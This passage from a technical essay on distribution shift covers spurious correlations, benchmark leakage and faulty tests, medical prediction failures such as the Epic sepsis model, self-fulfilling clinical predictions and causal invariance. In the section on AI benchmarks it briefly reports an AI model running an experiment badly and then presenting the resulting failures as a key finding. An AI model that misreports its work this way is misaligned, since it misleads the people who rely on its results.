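| 0.5 | 91% | 87% | 67% |
| 1 | 92% | 86% | 50% |

If the link reverses in the new environment, the ranking of the three classifiers also reverses, so the one with the best test score performs worst there. If the link is only half as strong, both classifiers that use it still outperform the one that doesn't.

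Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels together with nuisance features, inputs that carry no useful information about the outcome, can also be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated. For linear classifiers, they proved a lower limit on the error under shift that depends on both the label noise and the nuisance features. The negative correlation could arise because a flexible model can fit a mislabelled example by giving weight to irrelevant details that happen to distinguish it. If a model has 1,000 irrelevant inputs that vary independently, each with a weight of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.1, their combined effect on its output has a standard deviation of only about 0.1 in training. A shift that moves every one of them by 0.1 in the direction of its weight changes the output by 3. A shift in a random direction would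 do little harm, so the result depends on the kind of shift as well as on the noise.

### When a benchmark can detect a spurious correlation

Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues have argued since 2024 that benchmarks with a clean line cannot test whether models rely on spurious correlations. In a benchmark that could, models that exploit such correlations to raise their test scores should do worse elsewhere, which should break the line. Their condition for a valid benchmark, the spurious correlation reversal condition, requires a shift large enough that a predictor using a spurious correlation loses its advantage over a causal predictor, one that uses only direct causes. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) explains that after a small shift, the predictor using the spurious correlation may still be ahead. In the table above,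 the reversed link meets the reversal condition and the halved link does not. For w = 1, the two predictors break even when the link has lost about 59% of its strength.

Machlanski and colleagues illustrate the point with a regression,

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal input, r a set of non-causal inputs and s the strength of their link with the outcome. In training s = 1. A predictor with all inputs did better than one with x alone when s stayed at 1 in the test data, and worse when s became −1. If x and r are independent, with variance 1 for each input, the squared errors are 1 + (1 − s)²|b|² with all inputs and 1 + s²|b|² with x alone, so using all inputs pays as long as s is above one half. In spite of the condition's name, then, a link may only need to weaken enough, without changing sign.

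The satellite images may be an example of what Salaudeen and colleagues have in mind. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for spurious correlations, notes that the satellite test images are several years newer than the training images but do not reverse the correlations in the training data. The almost perfect line for the satellite images is therefore weak evidence that the models ignore such correlations.

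A good benchmark can still produce a clean line. Suppose that every model tested has w = 0.5 and that the models differ only in how much random error they add to their output. When the second link reverses, their scores still lie on a perfect line, with slope one third. A classifier that ignored the second input would then score 84%, well above the 63% that the line predicts from its test score. The benchmark meets the condition, but nobody has tested the model that would reveal this. Checking a benchmark therefore requires testing at least one model built without the suspect feature.

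Test scores also depend on the choice of environments. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour is a clue to the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version with three environments, two in which colour is strongly linked to the label and a third in which the link is reversed. Standard methods did well in the first two and badly in the third. Adding an environment with the usual link left a large difference between the worst and median results, while adding one with a reversed link brought them much closer, presumably because the training data could then include a case where colour misleads.

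### Benchmark scores of current models

For general-purpose AI models, "in-distribution" has no exact meaning, because few people outside the developers know what was in the training data. Buyers still rely on benchmark scores to judge how a model will do on their own work. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. It also gives models tasks from its staff's work and grades the results by hand against the standard it applies to employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found Fable 17 points ahead on the work tasks. None of the six models Hong tested met the employee standard.

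This resembles underspecification in that two models with equal scores differed greatly elsewhere. However, this is only one pair of models, and their predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, show no such gap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that each met 65% of the grading criteria. That round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which is few for comparing two averages. Work tasks may also simply require different skills than the benchmarks do. An index can hide such differences even among benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

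Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. In one of their own tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark that checks only final answers to well-posed questions would not reveal this weakness.

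A score can also mislead even when the distribution doesn't change. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, became a standard measure for new models after its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) says the company abandoned it because some of the tasks had appeared in models' training data and some of the tests were faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) also reports both problems.

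Leaked problems violate the assumption that the test problems are independent of the model. They may come from the distribution of interest, but the model depends on them, so Hoeffding's bound does not apply. If a model solves 60% of new problems and has memorised the answers to 30% of the test, it will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%. Testing on new problems from the same source would fix leakage, though not distribution shift, and bring the score back to 60%.

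Faulty tests are a measurement problem because the benchmark records a different loss from the one people care about. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. If the broken tasks rejected every correct solution, a perfect model would score about 70%.

### Reporting more than one score

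*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the unstated requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked problems, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Publishing these would make a score a better measure of performance on the benchmark's own distribution. Measuring performance under shift requires further tests, and D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds.

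A stratified test reports accuracy separately for each group or environment. If 90% of patients come from hospitals where a model is right in 95% of cases, and 10% from a hospital where it is right in 60%, the overall accuracy is 91.5%, and the problem is visible only in the separate results. The lowest figure, the worst-group accuracy, is the natural one to publish when a model must work for everybody. It is also the least certain, because small groups give noisy estimates and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten versions of a skin-disease classifier across skin types. They measured accuracy for one type on 109 images, for which Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Accuracy within some types varied more between versions than overall accuracy did, but sampling noise looked like an unlikely explanation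 for only one type, which had 798 images.

Shifted tests use data from a new environment or apply a specified change to the old data. For instance, D'Amour and colleagues tested ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease on images from a type of camera not used in training. The versions differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training, yet their results varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Readers can see such instability only if researchers report several runs.

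Contrastive tests change one aspect of an individual input and record how the output changes, which makes them small interventions. D'Amour and colleagues ran such a test on 100 versions of BERT, a language model, that were about equally accurate at rating how similar two sentences are. The versions' ratings correlated with human ones at 0.87 to 0.90. For many professions, each version rated how similar a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" was to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". The difference between the two ratings correlated with the actual share of women in each profession at about 0.3 in some versions and about 0.7 in others. The standard test scores did not show how much each version relied on gender.

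Looking inside the model might reveal such reliance without a purpose-built test. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, because two models can behave identically while one uses sound reasoning and the other a brittle shortcut. They concede that current methods often fall short, partly because explanations are also vulnerable to shift. In one case they cite, an internal feature that researchers had linked to a model's refusals in chat-formatted text failed to carry over to web text.

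Models therefore still need to be tested under interventions, and testers should state what each test changes, because good performance under one change is poor evidence of good performance under another. Among the 50 ResNet-50 runs, accuracy under one kind of image corruption had no clear correlation with accuracy under the others.

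## Failures observed in deployed medical systems

Medical prediction models provide some of the best-documented cases of distribution shift, because hospitals record what happened to their patients and outside researchers can sometimes check a model against those records. Most studies that do this report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

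### A chest X-ray classifier that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The screening task was simulated, so the network never influenced anyone's care. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana University's patient network.

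At Mount Sinai, 34% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, against about 1% at the NIH and in Indiana. An image's source was therefore a strong predictor of its label. Ranking the pooled test images by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to identify the institution, was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. The hospital is thus a confounder, since it affects both how an image looks and how likely it is to show pneumonia. In the Indiana test, all images came from one source, so the source could no longer help separate ill patients from healthy ones.

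Although the network's AUC fell from 0.931 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH data to 0.815 on Indiana's, it ranked Indiana's patients at least as well as those of either home institution. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The pooled score was higher because many of the comparisons behind it paired a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without, and the network could rank those pairs correctly from the hospital alone. The score of 0.931 therefore overstated how well the network detected pneumonia even within the home institutions.

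To measure the effect of the difference in prevalence, Zech and colleagues built five training sets. Every set had 10,000 patients from each institution and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the institutions.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same institutions | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
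| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed on images from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it performed on images from Indiana. Here, using the hospital as a cue does seem to have harmed detection itself, although Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the 95% intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

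Training at a single hospital would not remove clues of this kind. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

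### Diabetic retinopathy in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Around 2020, Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait ten weeks for a specialist to assess a photograph of their eyes. Google's deep-learning system identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could in principle return a result in under ten minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system.

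Google's system for screening eye images rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a quality threshold, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, which frustrated nurses who thought the eyes looked healthy. Slow internet connections delayed other results.

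The process of photographing the eye differed from that in the laboratory, but the signs of disease in the eye were presumably the same. An earlier validation on Thai patients, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, could hardly have revealed the problem, because all 25,326 of its images were gradable. If a system accepts 80% of images and is right on 90% of those, it gives a correct result for 72% of all images.

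The quality threshold probably also prevented some wrong diagnoses, and a high rejection rate does not mean that the accepted images were misread. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study of 7,651 patients in a national screening programme, reported 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease. The system detected 91.4% of those cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who read the same patients' images.

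### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from the record, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that the model's developers had used more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

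*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to a 2026 review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model identified 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

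Part of the gap arose because the two scores measured performance on different outcomes. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which one of the Michigan researchers called imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he added that Epic's analysis was not wrong (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Across outside evaluations, its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

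Another suspected cause is the model's use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so this input partly reflects their judgement and habits, which vary between hospitals. It may also arrive too late for doctors to learn anything new from an alert.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced a regression with fixed coefficients with a combination of many small decision trees, trained on each hospital's own records, and it predicts a clinical definition of sepsis based on suspected infection and organ dysfunction (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was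 between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four systems.

The improvement is real, but Epic changed the type of model, the outcome and the training data together, so the comparison can't show which change helped. The comparison also somewhat favours the second version, because the evaluation used the kind of outcome definition that this version was trained to predict. All four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how an untuned copy would have performed.

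Even after local tuning, the scores were not comparable across hospitals. Detecting 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. At the thresholds that detected 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Some published scores differ because of how they were calculated, not because of shift. At Emory, the AUC was 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted each patient's stay once, and 0.76 when they counted every prediction made during the stay.

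### Which cause, and how often

Comparing hospitals seldom isolates one cause, because patients, equipment, staff and record-keeping all differ at once. Indiana's X-rays came only from outpatients, whereas most of Mount Sinai's came from inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels also counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues could say more about prevalence than about these other differences because they varied prevalence themselves while holding the total number of cases fixed.

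Published failures are an even poorer guide to how often models fail. A disappointing result for a product used in hundreds of hospitals makes a good paper, while good results often come from the vendor. According to Wong and colleagues, hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, which leaves no result to publish. Performance also doesn't always fall at a new hospital. The second sepsis model had an AUC of 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, above the range Epic itself reported. In the X-ray study, performance was significantly better at the home hospital in three of five comparisons, and the other two relied on Indiana's 39 cases, which may be too few to show a moderate drop. Studies that test every model in every available environment, such as one covering nine intensive care databases, give a better estimate of the failure rate.

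### Deployment as an intervention

So far the environment differed for reasons unrelated to the prediction. But doctors use predictions to make decisions, and that can change the distribution even if the model never leaves the hospital that trained it. Let T be the treatment. Then

P(Y | X) = Σₜ P(T = t | X) × P(Y | X, T = t).

A model that predicts Y from X alone depends on the first factor, the doctors' past treatment habits. If the doctors then use the model to choose treatments, they replace that factor, and the distribution of Y given X changes even if every treatment works as well as before.

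Caruana and colleagues described a classic case in 2015. In data on pneumonia patients, those with asthma appeared to have a low risk of dying because hospitals gave them intensive care. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% die without it, while 10% of other patients die. A model trained on the records correctly predicts 5% for asthma patients, and this prediction will hold on any test set drawn from the same records. But it is accurate only while asthma patients receive intensive care. If the hospital withholds that care because the model rates them as low-risk, 20% of them will die.

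Alerts can also affect the labels that researchers use to evaluate them. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected when a patient had both a culture order and antibiotics. If a doctor orders both because of an alert, a false alarm may therefore be counted as a correct prediction. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They think a large effect is less likely because sepsis rates did not change when the second version came into use, and doctors had already been getting alerts from the first.

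### Harmful models that stay accurate

With asthma, acting on the prediction would make it false, and someone would eventually notice the deaths of supposedly low-risk patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which acting on a prediction makes it look more accurate. In its hypothetical example, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to reduce overtreatment. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a good prognosis, those with slow-growing tumours. But the fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

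Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of those with slow-growing tumours and 50 of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Without it, 70 and 30 survive. For a model that makes only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors for whom it predicted the better outcome and the share of non-survivors for whom it predicted the worse one. Before deployment, when patients with fast-growing tumours receive radiotherapy, these shares are 70/120 and 50/80, so the AUC is 0.60. After deployment, when those patients no longer receive it, both shares are 70/100, so the AUC rises to 0.70 even though 20 more patients have died.

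A useful model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that halves its rate of heart attacks.

| Decision based on the model | AUC before | AUC after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold radiotherapy from patients with a poor prognosis | 0.60 | 0.70 | 20 more deaths |
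| Give a preventive drug to high-risk patients | 0.70 | 0.60 | 20 fewer heart attacks |

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove general versions of both results for a model with one yes-or-no input, provided that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and that the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment never lowers the chance of the outcome, and doctors reserve it for those with a high predicted chance, the AUC cannot fall. How accurate the model was beforehand makes no difference. Under the same conditions one can work out whether deployment did harm from three facts: whether the outcome is desirable, whether everyone or no one got the treatment before, and whether the AUC went up or down. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so this is more useful as a warning than as a test. The 2023 preprint of the paper applies the warning to the 2021 sepsis study, whose low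 AUC could in part reflect successful treatment. The AUC alone cannot settle that.

Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, is more informative here. The radiotherapy model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated before and after deployment did not change any treatment that affects outcomes, so it was useless for treatment decisions. Poor calibration shows that something has changed but doesn't identify the cause, because sicker patients could produce the same figures as a withdrawn treatment.

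Retraining the model on the new records would make things worse. The retrained model would predict 30% for fast-growing tumours, be perfectly calibrated, and appear to justify withholding radiotherapy. Reweighting the records couldn't correct this, because they contain no patients with fast-growing tumours who received radiotherapy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar problem with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. If doctors withhold ECMO from patients with a predicted survival below 10%, and stem-cell transplant recipients fall below that threshold, nobody will notice when better machines could have saved some of them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) argues that even a prediction that doesn't change the outcome can prevent doctors from learning. If a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, the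 record is the same whether or not treatment would have saved them.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the safest check to be a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They also recommend models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would show a benefit of 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and none for slow-growing ones. But the centre could not have learned this from its own records, because they included only treated patients.

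### People who respond to a predictor

People sometimes change the inputs used to make predictions about them. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, model this as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader chooses a predictor. The follower can observe or query it, and intervenes on some of the inputs to serve their own goal. The leader knows which inputs the follower can change but may not know exactly what the follower wants.

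One example is an insurer who predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. Safety features prevent accidents, while colour is only correlated with claims. In this example, 20% of cars are red and have a 10% chance of a claim, compared with 5% for other cars. If every owner of a red car switches to another colour to get a lower quote, the insurer will charge every customer for a 5% risk, although claims still average 6%. A customer who adds safety features also gets a lower quote, but this reduces the real risk too.

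A predictor that uses only the direct causes of the outcome therefore can't be gamed in this way. If the outcome is a function of its causes plus independent noise, the best such predictor has the same squared error whatever the follower does, as did the predictor that used only C in the example with C, Y and E. Otherwise its error may vary, but only through covariate shift.

Using only causes can discard useful information, though. Kühne and colleagues consider a larger set of inputs, called the stable blanket, which can include effects of the outcome that the follower cannot manipulate. They prove that, for two common classes of follower goals, a predictor based on the stable blanket does at least as well as one based on the causes alone. For instance, adding the blood marker E to C cuts the mean squared error from 1 to 0.5 if nobody can alter E, but E must be left out if somebody can.

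These guarantees assume that the follower never intervenes on the outcome's mechanism. In medicine, whether this assumption holds depends on which variables the model includes. Radiotherapy is a direct cause of survival, so if the model includes treatment as an input, a new treatment policy changes only that input. If the model omits treatment, as at the imagined cancer centre, the same policy changes how survival depends on the remaining inputs, and the guarantees no longer apply.

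## What a known causal graph guarantees about predictions

With a correct causal graph, we can draw conclusions about new environments that training data alone can't support. The basic result is that if an intervention doesn't change the mechanism that produces the outcome, the outcome's distribution given its direct causes stays the same, however much everything else changes. The proof is short, and the guarantee can fail when the proof's conditions don't hold.

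### The outcome given its direct causes

The outcome's equation is Y := f(PA, U), where PA is the set of its direct causes, all observed, and U is its noise. The graph has no loops, so Y is not among the causes of PA. PA therefore depends only on the noise terms of other variables. Those terms are independent of U, so PA is too.

If someone intervenes on any variables other than Y, PA is still independent of U as long as the new equations create no loops and do not use U.

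When PA = p, the outcome Y equals f(p, U). Because U is independent of PA, it has the same distribution in these cases as in all others. The distribution of Y given PA = p is therefore the distribution of f(p, U). The intervention changed neither f nor the distribution of U, so the distribution of Y given PA is also unchanged.

Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the result to a 1943 paper by the economist Trygve Haavelmo. The result doesn't require a full causal graph. The equation for Y has to be right, but the inputs can depend on one another in any way, and hidden variables can affect them as long as they don't confound Y.

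The distribution of Y may well change. In the example with C, Y and E, if every patient's exposure C rises by 10, severity Y also rises by 10 on average. But patients with a given exposure still have the same average severity, so a predictor built on that average remains correct.

### The lowest worst-case risk

A stable relation can be weak, so the result above doesn't yet show that the causal predictor is preferable. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that it is the best choice in a worst-case sense. Let S be an invariant feature set, such as the direct causes of Y, and let f_S predict the average of Y given the inputs in S. Across all distributions in which Y has the same distribution given S as in training, no continuous function of the inputs has a lower worst-case squared error than f_S.

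The proof compares f_S with any rival predictor that also uses inputs outside S. For every environment Q in the class, there is another environment Q′ in the class that keeps the joint distribution of Y and the inputs in S, but draws all other inputs at random, independently of both. Those other inputs carry no information about Y in Q′, so the rival's error there is at least as large as that of f_S. The error of f_S is the same in Q′ as in Q, because f_S ignores the inputs that differ. The rival's error in Q′ is therefore at least as large as the error of f_S in Q. Since this holds for every Q, the rival's worst-case error cannot be lower than that of f_S. When S contains the direct causes, someone could create Q′ by randomising the other inputs.

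In the example, E := aY + N₃ and a = 1 in training. Predicting Y from C alone has an error of 1 whatever happens to E. The all-features predictor (C + E)/2 has an error of 0.5 in training and remains more accurate than C alone for any a between about 0.38 and 2.62. Outside that range it is less accurate, and its error grows without limit as a moves further away. Using C alone therefore protects against large changes in a, but its error is twice as large as necessary when nothing changes.

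Whether C or (C + E)/2 predicts better on average depends on how a varies. If a varies around 1 with variance v, the average error of (C + E)/2 is 0.5 + 0.5v, which is below C's error of 1 as long as the standard deviation of a is below 1. If a varies around 0, the average error of (C + E)/2 is 1.5 + 0.5v, which is always above C's. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a general version for predictors fitted to data pooled from several environments. When the coefficients vary around zero, the causal predictor is at least as good on average. When they vary around another value, the causal predictor is better on average once they vary enough.

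The theorem holds for every invariant feature set, and each set has its own class of distributions. If the laboratory never changes how it measures the marker, C and E together form an invariant set, and (C + E)/2 has the lowest worst-case risk over the changes that remain possible. The choice of predictor therefore depends on which mechanisms can change. In the table below, each column after the first changes one mechanism and keeps the other two fixed. Among predictors that use only E, 2E/3 performs best in training.

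| Predictor | Training | Variance of C becomes 4 | Y := −C + N₂ | a becomes −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| (C + E)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2E/3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 6 |

A causal predictor is robust to changes in everything except the mechanism that produces the outcome. That mechanism changes in the third column, as it might if exposure began to confer immunity. The causal predictor then has an error of 5, while guessing zero for everybody has an error of only 2. Both predictors that use the marker do much better, because the marker still reflects severity as it did before.

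### Effects that can stay in the model

A selection diagram is the causal graph with an added shift node, which has an arrow to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the source and the target. A set of inputs that separates the outcome from the shift node is an invariant feature set.

A set separates (in full, d-separates) two nodes if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. If a path passes through V in a chain (→ V →) or branches out from V in both directions (← V →), including V in the set blocks the path. If two arrows meet at V (→ V ←), the path is blocked unless the set includes V or something downstream of V.

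Kostin and colleagues use a simplified graph of skin cancer, in which genetic predisposition and sun exposure cause the disease and the disease causes two symptoms. The source and target populations have different skin tones, so the shift node points to one of the symptoms, mole colour. The arrows from the shift node and from cancer meet at mole colour, so the path between the two is blocked unless the model uses mole colour to make its prediction.

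For example, suppose that among patients with the same causes, 20% have cancer in both populations, and 80% of those with cancer have a dark mole. Among healthy patients, 10% have a dark mole in the source and 40% in the target. A dark mole then means a 67% chance of cancer in the source and a 33% chance in the target. The chance of cancer given the causes alone is 20% in both populations, but once the mole's colour is known, the chance also depends on which population the patient comes from.

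The other symptom is unshifted in this example, so the model can use it along with the two causes, which makes three of the four inputs. When there are no hidden confounders, a rule gives the largest invariant set, called the stable blanket. The rule starts with all inputs and removes the direct effects of the outcome whose mechanisms may have changed, together with everything downstream of them. If doctors refer patients for a biopsy because of a mole's colour, the referral is removed too, since it carries the same unstable information. A cause of the outcome can stay even if it has shifted.

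Often nobody knows whether the second symptom has shifted, so the causes alone and the causes with that symptom are both candidates. The larger set predicts better if the symptom is stable, but may predict much worse if it isn't. Kostin and colleagues point out that no amount of source data is enough to choose between them. With hidden confounders, there can also be many largest invariant sets instead of one. For d inputs there can be up to 2^(d/4), or 1,024 for 40 inputs, even if the graph and the shifts are fully known.

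The graph is itself an assumption. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, notes that nobody can infer causal relations from observational data without causal assumptions that the data can't refute. Similarly, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that researchers can test whether a feature set is invariant across the training environments, but must assume it will also be invariant in the next one. They believe nothing useful can be proved without an assumption of this kind.

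### Predicting a cause from its effects

In many tasks all the inputs are effects of the outcome, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease from symptoms alone. The causal predictor then has no inputs to use and gives every patient the same prediction. Its accuracy doesn't change as long as the prevalence of the disease stays the same, but it is useless for diagnosis.

A predictor that works from causes to effects can stay as it is under covariate shift, whereas one that works from effects to causes needs a correction by Bayes' rule under label shift. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models*, derive the correction from the stable mechanism P(X | Y):

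P′(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P′(Y) / Σ P(X | y) P′(y), with the sum over all outcomes y.

Every term on the right comes from the training data except P′(Y), the new frequency of each outcome. Label shift is therefore comparatively easy to correct, since only one number is unknown when the outcome is yes-or-no.

Unlabelled inputs can supply that number. Suppose 34% of the patients at a new hospital have the symptom that 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have. If a share p of the patients is ill, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.34, so p is 30%, which the hospital can work out without diagnosing anyone. The chance of illness given the symptom is then 0.27/0.34, or 79%, compared with 50% when a tenth of patients are ill. The method requires that different prevalences produce different input distributions, so it fails if the symptom is equally common among ill and healthy people.

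It also requires that only the prevalence changed. Suppose instead that 10% of patients are still ill, but the symptom has spread from 10% to about 28% of healthy people, perhaps because of pollen. The hospital again sees the symptom in 34% of its patients, but only 26% of those with it are ill. Anyone who assumes label shift would estimate 79%. Schölkopf and colleagues propose a way to tell which factor changed, but it relies on further assumptions about the form of the mechanism and its noise. With one yes-or-no symptom, the two explanations fit the unlabelled data equally well.

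Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf add in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that inferring causes from effects can be unstable even when the mechanism is simple, since a small error in measuring the effect may correspond to a large difference in the cause. New kinds of input are also a problem. People write 7s with and without a crossbar by the same process, but a classifier trained to reverse that process using only uncrossed 7s has never seen a crossed one.

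Kilbertus and colleagues' remedy is to run the causal model forwards. To classify a picture of a cat, one could render a library of three-dimensional objects from every angle until a rendering reproduces the picture. With a correct deterministic model and a finite list of possible causes, this search always finds a valid cause if there is one. It may take far too long, so they suggest using an ordinary classifier to propose candidates and the causal model to check them.

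### Hidden common causes

The invariance proof requires the outcome's noise to be independent of its observed causes. Hidden confounders can violate this condition and can also make otherwise harmless inputs unusable.

*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) considers diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the records omit, raises the risk of cancer and is associated with taking aspirin. Suppose smoking affects aspirin use, and a new hospital prescribes aspirin by a different rule. The shift node then points to aspirin.

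Every useful set of inputs then fails the separation test. Using aspirin opens the path shift → aspirin ← smoking → cancer. Using pain without aspirin opens the path shift → aspirin → pain ← cancer. Using both inputs blocks the second path but leaves the first open. Only the empty set passes, and a model with no inputs must predict the same risk for everyone. If the hospital recorded smoking, smoking would block the first path and aspirin would block the second, so a model could safely use all three inputs.

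A hidden variable that affects both the outcome and one of its direct causes does more damage, because the distribution of Y given that cause is then no longer invariant. Suppose that

C := H + N₁, Y := C + H + N₂,

where H is an unrecorded frailty that raises both exposure and severity, and all three noise sources are independent standard normal variables. Raising C by 1 raises Y by 1. But in the training data frail patients have both higher exposure and more severe disease, so a regression of Y on C has a slope of 1.5. As Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, note, this bias remains even with unlimited data.

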